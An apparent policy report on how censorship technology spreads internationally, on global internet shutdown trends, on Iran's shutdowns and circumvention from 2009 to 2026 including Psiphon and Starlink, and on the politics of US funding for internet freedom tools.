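A government that wants censorship tools more precise than a shutdown no longer has to develop them. In September 2025, hacktivists published about 572 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company that sells national filtering systems, and from a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company. Journalists and researchers had already spent about a year studying more than 100,000 of the company's documents.

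InterSecLab, a research group that took part in the investigation, identified government customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and one more in a country it could not name. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) gives the local background to each sale:

| | When Geedge began work | What had happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Around 2019 | A new president took office promising to listen to the public |
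| Ethiopia | Around 2021 | War had broken out in Tigray in 2020 |
| Pakistan | 2023 | The previous, Canadian supplier had left |
| Myanmar | 2023 | The army had seized power in 2021 |

These events have little to do with American support for internet freedom and fit domestic motives better, though the table can't show what officials said to each other when they decided to buy. Geedge's work inside China also served non-political purposes. A project in Jiangsu province dealt with scams, and files from the city of Quanzhou list rules against gambling and prostitution.

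Western companies also helped build Pakistan's firewall, even though Washington was paying people to get around such systems. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the first version, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. After Sandvine withdrew in 2023, Geedge supplied a new version with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Thales replied that its part, which manages software licences, has nothing to do with surveillance. Global Voices adds that Geedge built on hardware Sandvine had left behind, so Pakistan still had a firewall after losing a Western supplier.

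Circumvention tools are nevertheless among Geedge's main targets. The company helped Myanmar's army block 55 apps, including Tor, Signal and WhatsApp. Tong and Cai (2025) report in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* that Geedge keeps a shared database of VPN servers, proxies and bridges from all its deployments. Once one customer identifies a server, the others can block it almost immediately. A censor's response to an American-funded tool in one country can therefore hurt users in another, so provoking censors could do more harm than it did when each worked alone.

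In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million working web domains from the leak and tested them from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked domains that were missing from the two lists researchers most often use to measure censorship, so earlier studies may have missed a lot of blocking. The leaked files include server lists for NordVPN, a commercial service, and domains belonging to Psiphon, which has received American government money. Geedge was interested in both, but the lists were compiled for different purposes and can't show which kind of tool it pursued harder.

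Profit partly explains this trade. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, quotes an essay that lists financial targets and competitive bidding, along with ideology, as influences on Chinese censorship. Tong and Cai note that the sales fit Beijing's stated plans for digital cooperation abroad, but the leak contains no explicit order from the state. Companies with products to sell will look for customers regardless of what American officials say about internet freedom.

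### Worldwide counts

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 the year before. Conflict triggered 125 of them and protests triggered 64. In 2016, shutdowns affected only 28 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Part of the increase may come from better monitoring, because the coalition that collects the reports grew from about 70 organisations to more than 366 over the same decade. The total also counts national blackouts together with blocks on single platforms and a cut in one township in Myanmar.

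India, an electoral democracy that the American programmes did not target, had 65 shutdowns, more than three times as many as Russia. This is evidence against the idea that American sponsorship explains the worldwide rise in shutdowns. Governments also targeted satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024, a clear case of counter-innovation against a new way of getting online.

Blocking of circumvention tools is common but far from universal. *Tunnel Vision* (Baker, Berglund and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 countries. In 21 of them, the authorities had tried to block VPNs or other circumvention tools within the previous five years, one of the researchers told TechRadar (*From age verification to weakening encryption*). In 17, people had experienced blocks on encrypted services such as Signal.

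The broadest measure is *Freedom on the Net*, an annual index from Freedom House, an American non-profit that has long received much of its money from the US government. Its researchers answer 21 questions about each country, covering obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights, and convert the answers into a score from 0 (least free) to 100. The 2026 edition covers June 2025 to May 2026 and records the sixteenth yearly decline in a row. Scores fell in 16 countries, rose in eight and stayed the same in 14. Iran's score fell from 13 to 9 (Radio Farda, *فریدام هاوس*, 2026). Only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries rated free (Hendrix and Jahangir, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, 2026).

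Freedom House paused its work on 34 countries, so its newest figures cover only 38, which it picked to represent different regions and kinds of government. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) found declines in 28 of 72 countries, or 39 percent, and gains in 17. The newest figures show declines in a similar share of countries, 42 percent, but the smaller sample is a weaker basis for statements about the whole world.

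The sixteen consecutive declines go back to the 2011 edition, close to the time of Clinton's speeches, but the Arab uprisings and the rapid spread of smartphones date from the same years. Freer countries have also lost ground. In 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, scores fell in nine of the 18 countries rated free, and hardly any of these governments had reason to fear American circumvention tools. Many democracies now restrict the internet for their own reasons, such as keeping children off social media.

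The largest gain in internet freedom in 2026 was in Bangladesh, where an uprising had removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024 even though her government cut off the internet during the protests. The Gambia, which also improved, had removed its long-serving ruler almost a decade earlier. In both countries political change came before a freer internet, whereas the internet freedom agenda relied on a freer internet to bring political change.

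### How much the policy itself explains

The policy probably explains little of the growth of national censorship systems. China's system began too early to be a response to it, and Russia's grew fastest after protests at home and during a war. Geedge's customers had local reasons to buy, and shutdowns are common in countries the agenda did not target. The policy could still have sped up censorship somewhat. Officials in Beijing or Moscow may have found it easier to get money for filters once they could describe American grants as a threat, but only their budget papers could show how much difference this made.

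The policy explains more of the blocking aimed at the tools it paid for, since a censor can't block a program that doesn't exist. But users can still be better off overall if they get, say, two years of access before a censor learns to block a tool. The harm comes when the new filter also cuts off people who weren't using the tool, or when the censor shares its methods with other governments. China's filter for random-looking traffic and Geedge's shared database show that both can happen, though commercial VPNs and homegrown tools also gave censors a reason to develop such methods.

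The agenda's effect on official language is the easiest to document, because the Chinese government answered Clinton directly. The language matters if calling a tool American makes it easier to punish the people who use it, but that would be a different harm from building a firewall.

The American aid cuts of early 2025 offer a rough test of whether American sponsorship provoked stronger censorship. According to CEPA, the cuts ended support for developers of anti-censorship technology and for groups that assisted journalists. If sponsorship had been the main provocation, censorship should have begun to ease. Instead, 2025 set a record for shutdowns, and Russia and Iran imposed some of their harshest controls in the year that followed. This evidence is limited because one year is a short time, some American funding survived, and governments seldom dismantle censorship equipment they have already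 bought. A fairer test would be whether governments that have not yet bought such equipment become less interested in it.

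## Iran from 2009 to 2026

Iranians have protested in large numbers at least five times since 2009, millions of them have used American-funded circumvention tools, and the country spent most of the first five months of 2026 cut off from the global internet. Every step of the causal chain has therefore been tested in Iran, some more than once.

### Twitter and the 2009 election

On 15 June 2009, three days after Iran's disputed presidential election, State Department official Jared Cohen asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have taken the service down during the day in Tehran. Twitter moved the work to the middle of the night in Iran and said the decision was its own. Western commentators were already calling the protests a "Twitter revolution".

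Later research found that few protesters had used Twitter. The social media analytics company Sysomos counted 19,235 accounts registered in Iran on the eve of the election, roughly one for every 3,700 people. Al Jazeera's fact-checkers could confirm only about 60 accounts active in Tehran during the protests. Sympathisers abroad had set their location to Tehran to confuse the police, which made the number of Twitter users there look larger than it was. In *The Twitter Devolution* (2010), the journalist Golnaz Esfandiari reported that protesters had organised mainly by word of mouth, text message, email and blogs, while much of the talk on Twitter was in English and between people outside Iran.

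The internet did more to get pictures out of Iran. On 20 June 2009 a bystander filmed the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, a 26-year-old woman shot at a protest in Tehran, and within days people around the world had seen the video. The publicity did not restrain the security forces. The authorities said about 36 people died that summer, while the opposition said 72.

Few people on the streets were using the service that Cohen's request protected, so the request can't have done much for collective action. But it gave Iranian officials a documented link between the American government and a tool they associated with the protests.

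### A network that works without the outside world

Iranian officials had talked about a separate domestic network since the mid-2000s, before the Twitter request, and by 2012 they were building it. The National Information Network consists of Iranian websites, apps and data centres that can stay connected to each other when the state cuts connections abroad. In *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, Madory (2026), who analyses internet traffic for the company Kentik, recalls mapping the network from the inside in 2012. He found that it used the kind of addresses offices use for their private networks, which traffic on the public internet is not routed to. A bank with such an address can serve customers in Isfahan during a shutdown but can't be reached from Berlin.

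Iran's domestic network makes a shutdown less disruptive because card payments and taxi apps can keep running. The state also has few international gateways to close. According to Aceto and colleagues, one state company carries most of Iran's international traffic, and the only other gateway mainly serves universities.

American sanctions have probably helped the project. Many foreign companies refuse connections from Iran, and a telecommunications official estimated in May 2026 that sanctions made about 30 percent of foreign sites inaccessible, Agence France-Presse reported in Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). An Iranian business that can't rely on foreign hosting has another reason to use a domestic company.

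Still, the network is a weak substitute for the internet. The economist Hassan Mansur, quoted in *Iran* (Ameri, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, says that Iran lacks the strong search engines, cloud services and social platforms that let China do without foreign ones. Many Iranians also avoid the government-backed messaging apps because they assume the security services can read them.

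### The contest over Psiphon

Before the long shutdowns, the Iranian state mostly fought circumvention tools one by one. Ronald Deibert, Joshua Oliver and Adam Senft compared how it treated Psiphon at two elections, using the company's own data. Citizen Lab's *Iranian Censorship Strategy Shows Increasing Political Sophistication, Research Reveals* (2019) summarises what they found. (Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, originally developed Psiphon.)

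In 2013 the censors slowed connections, which made Psiphon unusable, and kept censorship tight throughout the election period, drawing criticism at home and abroad. By 2016 more than a million Iranians used Psiphon every day, but the censors could now single it out, which made censorship less politically damaging for the government. They blocked it in the most sensitive weeks and left it alone during the official campaign, when more people were watching. Government leaders then boasted of the lack of censorship on voting day, only days after the censors had targeted Psiphon.

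Blocking could also lead people to use circumvention tools. During the protests at the turn of 2018, the government blocked Telegram, then the country's most popular messaging app. New installations of Psiphon rose from the usual 25,000 to 40,000 a day to 700,000 a day for five days, according to the University of Toronto's *How an app developed by U of T's Citizen Lab helped Iranians*. The company estimates that about 40 percent of Iran's internet users began using Psiphon daily. In 2022, about 30 million Iranians used VPNs that the American government paid for, according to internal State Department figures obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, whose story To Vima carried.

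Both estimates come from organisations with an interest in reporting high numbers. Even if the true figures were half as large, they would be far above anything the free subscriptions achieved in Beijing, probably because the Iranian government took away services people already depended on and had no good replacement for. In ordinary times, then, the first three steps of the chain worked in Iran: the tools existed, people could reach them, and people wanted to use them.

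### Five shutdowns

Circumvention tools need an internet connection, which the state has repeatedly cut since 2019. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by the Georgia Tech monitoring project IODA, and *IRAN* (2026), by Filterwatch, a group that tracks Iranian censorship, trace how the state's shutdown methods changed up to January 2026. The last row of the table adds the wartime shutdown that followed.

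| | Trigger | Method | Length | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | Withdrew routes | 5 to 7 days | National network, scattered links abroad |
| September–October 2022 | Protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody | Cut mobile networks from 4 pm to midnight, blocked apps | 13 days in a row, about 100 hours | Fixed lines, mobile outside curfew hours |
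| June 2025 | War with Israel | Filtered traffic at the border | 2.5 to 4 days near-total, about two weeks in all | National network, some VPNs |
| January 2026 | Protests over the economy | Filtered traffic at the border | 10 days near-total, almost 20 before wider access | At first, little except satellite links |
| 28 February–26 May 2026 | American and Israeli air strikes | Filtered traffic at the border, exempted approved users | 88 days | National network, approved users, satellite links, costly VPNs |

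In 2019 the state disconnected networks mainly by withdrawing their routes, the announcements that show the rest of the internet how to reach a network. This cuts off everyone on the network, including the officials and companies the state would like to keep online. The 2022 curfews did less harm to the economy, because people could work online during the day and use fixed lines at night.

From June 2025 the state left most routes in place and discarded traffic at the border instead. Madory explains that withdrawing the main routes, as Egypt did in January 2011, would have made everyone in the country unreachable, whereas keeping them allowed the state to let chosen users through and stop everyone else.

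Some of the filtering technology may be Russian. Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) reports that Protei, a company with roots in St Petersburg, sells deep packet inspection systems and appears to list Iran's largest mobile operator as a client. It is unclear exactly what Protei supplied.

### January 2026

The protests began on 28 December 2025, after the rial had lost about 40 percent of its value since June. They reached more than 187 cities, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. At first the authorities disrupted connections only around places such as Tehran's Grand Bazaar and university district. VPN apps showed they were connected, but no data came through.

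On 8 January the protests grew sharply, and the Supreme National Security Council ordered a national shutdown. Internet traffic began to fall at about 8 pm and had almost stopped by 10:15. The authorities also cut off text messages, landlines, the National Information Network and even the privileged SIM cards held by insiders. One monitoring group thought the shutdown looked rushed.

Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention technique that used an ordinary Iranian connection could work during the shutdown. Every such tool first has to get a message out of the country. In June 2025 the filters still let some protocols through, and State Department officials estimate that about 20 percent of Iranians had limited access through American-funded VPNs. In January the state allowed traffic only for a few approved users, so a disguised connection had almost no ordinary traffic to hide among.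 However, Filterwatch collected reports of a few proxies that worked sporadically.

Some people tried to communicate without the internet. Noghteha, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, had more than 72,000 downloads from one app site between 8 and 10 January. Like Haystack, Noghteha has secret code that no independent expert had audited. It is based on Bitchat, an app in which researchers had found serious security flaws the previous summer.

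Access came back in stages. Text messages returned first, then domestic services, then Google Search on about 18 January. Broader connections resumed on 26 and 27 January, but only to services on an allowlist. Ordinary users could reach search engines, email, app stores, maps and ChatGPT, but still needed circumvention tools for Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X. WhatsApp, which most people could use before the protests, was now also blocked. Aceto and colleagues cite measurements that put traffic at 25 percent of its earlier level, while Filterwatch gives 59 percent for 12 February.

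Users had to identify themselves to get fuller access. Under a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants had to appear in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. Monitors abroad can hardly detect this kind of control, because they can see that a connection works but not that the user had to give a name to get it.

### Access as a privilege

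The state had this system largely ready when American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February, and it cut off the country within hours. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) found that far more traffic got through than in January, and that the amount kept growing as the government approved more users. Officials and loyal journalists had "white" SIM cards, which are exempt from filtering. In March a government spokesperson said that access went to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (ASL19, 2026) describes approved accounts on X that kept posting as the voice of the nation while most Iranians were offline.

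In April the government formally introduced "Internet Pro", a less restricted service for selected businesses and professionals. It gives a connection only to those whose complaints might hurt the government most, which is close to the escape from the dictator's dilemma that Morozov predicted in 2011.

The government justified the shutdown as a defence against spies and cyberattacks. That is more plausible for the February shutdown than for the January one, and NIAC argues for judging the two separately. But military officials and diplomats, the most likely targets of foreign hackers, kept their full access. The communications minister later said that attackers had still struck about 500 communications sites during the war.

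Clinton's prediction that governments would suffer for their restrictions also partly holds up. Official figures put the losses at about $37.7 million a day, or some $3.3 billion over 88 days. On 25 May a new presidential committee voted nine to two to restore access. An aide to the president then defended the decision by citing a poll in which only 8.2 percent of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions. The economic damage may have forced the government to restore access, but negotiators were also close to a firmer truce at the time, so the war's end could explain the timing equally well. Either way, the government had been willing to accept the losses for almost three months.

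The Iranian government also kept the internet slow after restoring access. Two days after the restoration began, 86 percent of connections were up but traffic was only about 40 percent of normal, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). In *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), Filterwatch gives a later traffic figure of 60 percent and suspects that the authorities opened the gateways so that monitors would report a recovery, but kept connections too slow to be of much use. The head of the state telecoms company said that service would take several days to recover after such a long disruption. In October, however, a government spokesperson admitted that officials were still slowing the internet on purpose, according to Radio Farda.

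NetBlocks, another monitoring group, called this the longest national shutdown in modern history. Madory notes that Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted nearly six months, though Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

### Starlink

A Starlink terminal connects to a satellite, so its traffic never passes through the Iranian gateway. Starlink, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, began accepting connections from Iran after the 2022 protests. Aceto and colleagues report that civil rights groups have since helped smuggle in around 50,000 terminals, about one for every 1,800 Iranians. In January Starlink reportedly waived its fees for Iranian users.

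After the January killings, the American government covertly sent about 6,000 more terminals, the first it had sent to Iran directly. It paid for them partly by diverting money from other internet freedom programmes. The shipment increased the number of terminals by roughly an eighth but came too late for the January protests.

Owners face several obstacles:

- **Jamming.** From 11 January the authorities broadcast interference that destroyed up to 80 percent of the data on Starlink connections in some areas, some of the time. Elsewhere the service worked fairly well.
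- **Price.** Kits that had sold for about $1,000 on the black market cost more than $5,000 by April, according to people who spoke to Ameri. That is around two years of pay at the minimum wage.
- **The law.** Prakash (2026), in *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, gives the penalty for using Starlink as up to two years in prison. A recent law goes further and equates its use with espionage, for which the penalty is death. The police have searched roofs and homes for dishes.

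Satellite internet users still benefit from a VPN, because without one the authorities can locate them more easily. Psiphon's president said the company had about 18.4 million active Iranian users in January but detected only 1,500 people using its service over Starlink during the shutdown. That figure undercounts Starlink users, since some presumably used other VPNs or none, but it still suggests that few people who depend on circumvention tools could switch to satellites.

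Filterwatch reports that volunteers inside Iran used their Starlink terminals to connect thousands of other people in January. Newer satellites can communicate with ordinary mobile phones, which would remove the need for a smuggled dish, but nobody has reported Iranians using this in January. Everyone who relies on Starlink also depends on the goodwill of one private company.

Iranian officials disagree about how serious a threat Starlink is. On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Five days later Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the National Cyberspace Center, told state television that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals in January, but he did not explain how.

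*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets Hakami's remark mainly as an attempt to scare off buyers of satellite terminals. A power cut would stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries or generators might keep running. No other official in the material the group reviewed repeated the threat. But Hakami's reasoning fits the collateral damage rule. The national network made shutdowns less damaging for the state, and enough satellite terminals would make them far more damaging. Iran is far from that point, with one terminal for every 1,800 people.

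### What the connections achieved

The surviving connections let people stay in touch and get evidence out. Besides the shared terminals, Filterwatch describes a messaging app that ran over domestic infrastructure and served hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions. One user called the app's server "a lifesaver". The national network was down at first, so the app presumably relied on parts that survived or came back early. In the government's May poll, 31.9 percent of respondents said the restrictions had reduced their access to world news, and 30.7 percent said the restrictions had made it harder to talk to family and friends. More people, 47.5 percent, mentioned harm to businesses and incomes.

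Accounts and photographs of the January crackdown reached the outside world, but not enough to establish how many people died. Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, suggested that at least 5,000 and perhaps as many as 20,000 people were killed, according to Global Voices. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that HRANA, an American-based rights group, put the number in the thousands. Prakash adds that the lack of verifiable information made it easier for the government to dismiss real footage as fabricated by AI.

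Estimates of deaths in the earlier protests also vary. OONI's *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019) cited Amnesty International's first count for November 2019, more than 100 dead, and noted that the authorities disputed it. Amnesty later counted more than 300, and Reuters, citing Iranian officials, reported about 1,500. For the 2022 protests, Iran's state security council reported about 200 deaths and a UN fact-finding mission reported 551.

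The tools did not prevent these killings, and the Islamic Republic is still in power. The protests of 2022 are a better test of circumvention tools than January 2026, when hardly anyone could use them. In 2022 fixed lines stayed on, tens of millions of people had VPNs, videos spread around the world and the protests went on for months. Many women have since stopped covering their hair in public, though nobody can say how much VPNs contributed to this change. The first five steps of the causal chain worked, but the sixth did not. The government survived because its forces were willing to shoot, arrest and execute people.

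Better internet connections in January might have saved some lives by warning people away from streets where the security forces were shooting, but they might also have brought more people into those streets.

### The charge of foreign interference

Iranian officials can cite several American and Israeli actions to support the claim that Starlink is a foreign weapon. The American government smuggled in terminals. Mora Namdar, one of the officials who pushed for this, had publicly called for American support for a secular democracy in Iran. During the protests President Trump told Iranians that help was on its way, and analysts said this brought more people onto the streets because they expected air strikes, which did not come. In September 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a Starlink terminal at the United Nations. *Starlink* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster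 Press TV, says Israel admitted smuggling in terminals during the unrest and calls this proof of a threat to national sovereignty.

Iran also has a legal complaint that does not depend on any conspiracy. Starlink operates there without a telecoms licence or permission to use the radio spectrum. Norway and the United States share responsibility for the system's registration. In November 2025 a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecoms, urged Norway to have the unauthorised terminals switched off. The board can't enforce its decisions, and the service continued.

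But Tehran had already accused Washington of organising the January protests when the American terminals arrived. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that Tehran offered no evidence, and Aghamiri still calls the protests a coup. The security forces also killed protesters in 2009 and 2019, when nobody in Iran had Starlink. The shipment therefore can't explain the January crackdown, and the government would probably have blamed foreigners without it.

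The charge does not seem to have persuaded the public to accept the restrictions, either. Fewer than one in ten respondents to the May poll supported restrictive internet policies, even though the poll followed weeks of war with the United States and Israel, when suspicion of foreign agents should have been at its height. However, the president's aide who published the poll wanted the internet reopened, and the question was about restrictions in general, not Starlink or its users.

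The greater danger is to the terminals' owners. A terminal that an Iranian bought to keep an online shop running looks the same to the police as one that Washington sent to an activist. Once the American government is known to supply terminals, prosecutors can more easily present any owner as a foreign agent, including the tens of thousands who got theirs some other way. How often this has happened is unknown because Iranian courts publish little about such cases.

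## What government sponsorship added and what it cost

Public money paid for things that companies had little reason to provide. A VPN company needs paying customers, and many of the people who most need a VPN can't pay. An Iranian student, for example, has little money and no bank card that works abroad, and paying a foreign VPN company may leave a record that the police could find. A sponsor can give that student a VPN for free.

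Free tools also need spare capacity for surges like the one that followed Iran's block on Telegram, and a business would lose money keeping servers ready for users who pay nothing. People in China can buy circumvention from the "airports", but most of the airports that researchers tested blocked Falun Gong's websites. Sponsorship therefore adds the most where users are poor or sellers have reasons to censor.

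Some of the money went to work that users never see. The Open Technology Fund pays to maintain free software on which many privacy tools depend, and Hogg adds that it backed tools that work with little or no connectivity, a new standard for encrypted group messaging, and Geneva. Companies tend to neglect shared code because the one that fixes a flaw pays for all the work, while its rivals benefit too. The Fund also pays outside specialists to look for security flaws, which nobody did for Haystack until Iranians were already testing it. It has also supported OONI, whose volunteers test their own connections to find out which sites their governments block. Developers need these measurements to repair their tools, but few customers would buy them.

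The US Agency for Global Media says that more than two billion people use Fund-supported technology every day. That figure presumably includes WhatsApp users, since WhatsApp uses encryption from the makers of Signal, to whom the Fund gave nearly $3 million. A small grant for shared code can reach far more people than a grant for servers. But it is hard to say how much of this use the Fund caused, because WhatsApp could have afforded to develop its own encryption, and a Chinese programmer wrote Shadowsocks without any grant.

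### Snowden, ZunZuneo and the platforms

In June 2013 journalists began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government. They showed the agency breaking into networks around the world and demanding foreigners' data from Google, Yahoo and Facebook. As Goldsmith points out, they also indicated that the agency was secretly trying to defeat the kind of encryption tools that the State Department was promoting and funding to protect activists' messages.

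The conflict predated the leak. Washington had set up a military Cyber Command seven months before Clinton's first speech on internet freedom, and in 2012 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had used a cyberattack to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. In the 2010 speech, Clinton condemned cyberattacks and, eight paragraphs later, announced support for tools that foreign governments saw as interference in their own networks. Goldsmith calls this hypocrisy, though he accepts that interfering in a network to promote democracy is morally different from interfering to undermine it. He is concerned with the consequences of the hypocrisy. Snowden's documents gave other governments both a reason and an excuse to take control of their networks.

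The leak probably did less damage among the people who used the tools. In one presentation, titled "Tor Stinks", the NSA conceded that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time, which was better publicity for Tor than a State Department endorsement. Nine years after the leak, about 30 million Iranians were using American-funded VPNs. Someone who fears arrest in Tehran may worry less about the NSA seeing their traffic than a European official or a journalist investigating the American military would.

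The US Agency for International Development betrayed the users of ZunZuneo, a text-messaging service for Cubans. The Associated Press revealed in April 2014 that the agency had secretly created the service, which started in 2010, attracted at least 40,000 subscribers and closed in 2012. Contractors used companies in Spain and the Cayman Islands to hide the American connection. They planned to attract people with messages about football, music and weather, and later to send political ones that might bring crowds into the street. Meanwhile they collected information about the subscribers, including their political leanings. The agency replied that the programme was lawful, and "discreet" rather than covert.

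ZunZuneo's designers used Zuckerman's cute cat theory as a plan, enlisting people who only wanted football scores. Unlike Tor users, ZunZuneo subscribers could not find out who funded the service and decide whether to accept the risk. The affair also gave hostile governments a real example to cite against later foreign apps, including those with no connection to the US government.

American companies' profits were a third source of distrust. The United States demanded that governments leave the internet unregulated while its own firms dominated it, and Goldsmith notes that the policy helped those firms win huge shares of foreign markets. By 2018 European regulators had fined Google $2.7 billion for abusing its power in search and were pursuing Apple for $15.3 billion in unpaid taxes. The companies also didn't reliably support the policy. Apple complied with Chinese security demands while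 fighting some American ones in court, and Google and Amazon stopped allowing domain fronting when it threatened their business.

### Goldsmith's case and the replies

Goldsmith credits the agenda with helping global online commerce grow, but thinks it failed at nearly everything else. His main argument is that a government can coerce the people and companies within its borders, including those that run the network, and that American officials "never really had a plan to fight this logic". Clinton had warned in 2010 that countries restricting information risked walling themselves off from progress. By 2018 China still censored the internet, yet it had nearly 800 million users and several of the world's largest internet companies.

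Goldsmith also sees a failure at home. During the 2016 presidential election, Russian operatives stole Democratic Party emails and ran false social media accounts, exploiting the openness that Washington recommended to others. He therefore wants the United States to consider giving up some operations in foreign networks if its adversaries give up similar operations in American ones. He admits that the two sides would struggle to agree on terms and check compliance. They would also have to decide whether paying for Psiphon counts as an operation. Moscow and Beijing would presumably say it does, so dissidents might lose their tools under a bargain meant to protect American elections.

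The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Goldsmith's essay with three replies. In *The Limits of Supply-Side Internet Freedom*, David Kaye (2018), then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, objected that Goldsmith treated online freedom as an American export. Kaye argued that people everywhere want access and privacy whatever Washington does, and that describing these as American goods helps authoritarian governments dismiss them as "digital colonialism". The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden were also paying for work on online freedom, and hundreds of local groups were citing UN resolutions in their own courts and parliaments.

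Kaye's evidence of demand included a digital rights conference in Toronto that drew more than 2,500 people, 1,000 more than the year before. Activists are a poor sample of the public, so the Iranians who installed Psiphon and the Chinese customers of the airports are better evidence for his view. The organisers also told him that hundreds more people would have come with funding, which shows that people can want something badly and still need someone else to pay for it.

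Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully (2018), in *Internet Freedom Without Imperialism*, criticised what the agenda contained. It promoted free speech and free markets but treated privacy mainly as a help to speech, so European data protection law looked like an obstacle to freedom when Europeans saw it as part of freedom. The agenda's two principles could also conflict. Facebook's rule that users give their real names restricts anonymous speech, but a government committed to leaving companies alone can't object. (Opponents of the rule successfully challenged it in Germany.)

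Jansen Reventlow and McCully also doubted that repression was always a response to American policy. In 2014, for example, Kenya used a colonial law from 1958 to charge the blogger Robert Alai over a tweet about the president. Jansen Reventlow and McCully preferred to hold governments to the human rights treaties they had ratified. Citing a treaty gives a censor's critics a stronger argument than citing American values, but not much more power to stop the censorship. Turkey helped submit the 2016 UN resolution on rights online and blocked Wikipedia less than a year later.

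In *The De-Americanization of Internet Freedom*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2018) drew from Goldsmith's essay three possible explanations for the internet freedom agenda's failure. American officials may have expected too much of information. The agenda may have worked so well as an economic project that other governments felt they had to fight back. Or it may have contradicted itself, since Washington asked for complete deregulation along with strong copyright protection and then broke into foreign networks. The first explanation would call for lower expectations, the second for separating the agenda from trade policy, and the third for some regulation of companies and spies. Pozen suggested that internet freedom might do better as it became detached from American interests.

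The American funding cuts of 2025 were a rough test of that idea. As Kaye would have predicted, demand for uncensored access persisted. But other funders did not replace the money fast enough to keep the tools secure. Goldsmith's critics make a good case that internet freedom is more than an American project, but much of its funding still came from the United States in 2025.

### One government's budget

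A tool that depends on one government for funding can fail without any action by a censor. A political dispute in Washington can stop the grant, even if the dispute has nothing to do with the country where people use the tool. The operators pay for servers and bandwidth every month, so without the grant they have to turn some users away, and those people may switch to something less safe. The developers find other jobs, and when the money returns, nobody may remember how the tool last disguised its traffic.

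In June 2020, Michael Pack, the new head of the Agency for Global Media, dismissed the Open Technology Fund's leaders and tried to replace its board. The Fund's outgoing chief executive, Libby Liu, said lobbyists wanted to steer money to closed-source tools, whose code outsiders can't inspect. An appeals court stopped the takeover of the board, and Congress then wrote the Fund's mission into law.

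That law did not protect the Fund for long. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to eliminate everything not required by law and to cut the rest to the legal minimum. Kari Lake, one of his appointees there, tried to cut off the Fund's money, and the Fund sued. It survived, and Congress gave it $40.5 million for fiscal 2026, about 7 percent less than the $43.5 million budget it reported in 2024.

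The uncertainty may have done more harm than the cut, because developers can't hire people for two years on a grant that may stop in two months. According to Hogg, the administration requested $153 million in its 2026 budget to close the agency. Its 2027 budget would move international broadcasting and related work into a $238 million State Department account. The secretary of state could shift that money between recipients without guaranteeing any of them their past funding. Hogg supports the reorganisation but wants an exception for the Fund that would provide at least $60 million and require notice to Congress before anyone pauses or transfers its money.

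Funding cuts came at a bad time for Iran. On 28 January 2026, as Iranians were coming out of their January shutdown, two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that many of the groups maintaining tools for Iran faced closure because of the cuts. The senators noted that Congress had authorised $15 million a year for the Fund's work on Iran in fiscal 2025 and 2026 (Office of Senator Lankford, 2026). But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

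The administration was meanwhile diverting money from other internet freedom programmes to buy Starlink terminals. At $1,000 each, the black-market price before the shutdown, the roughly 6,000 terminals would have cost $6 million, enough to pay for about seven million VPN users for a year at the Fund's $0.07 per user per month. The terminals are the better purchase during a complete shutdown, because VPNs don't work and dozens of people can share one dish, but in ordinary months VPNs reach far more people. A sponsor that cuts one to pay for the other leaves users without good access in one of these situations, and its choice depends as much on politics in Washington at the time as on what Iranians need.

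### The fight over independence

On 17 June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would separate the Fund from the Agency for Global Media. One other Republican and five Democrats joined her. The amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) would make the Fund an independent non-profit with a bipartisan board of at least five people from outside the public sector, who would choose their own successors. The Fund would have to support open-source tools where practicable, pay attention to security audits, and choose projects through open competition with independent expert review. It could not spend federal money lobbying on legislation.

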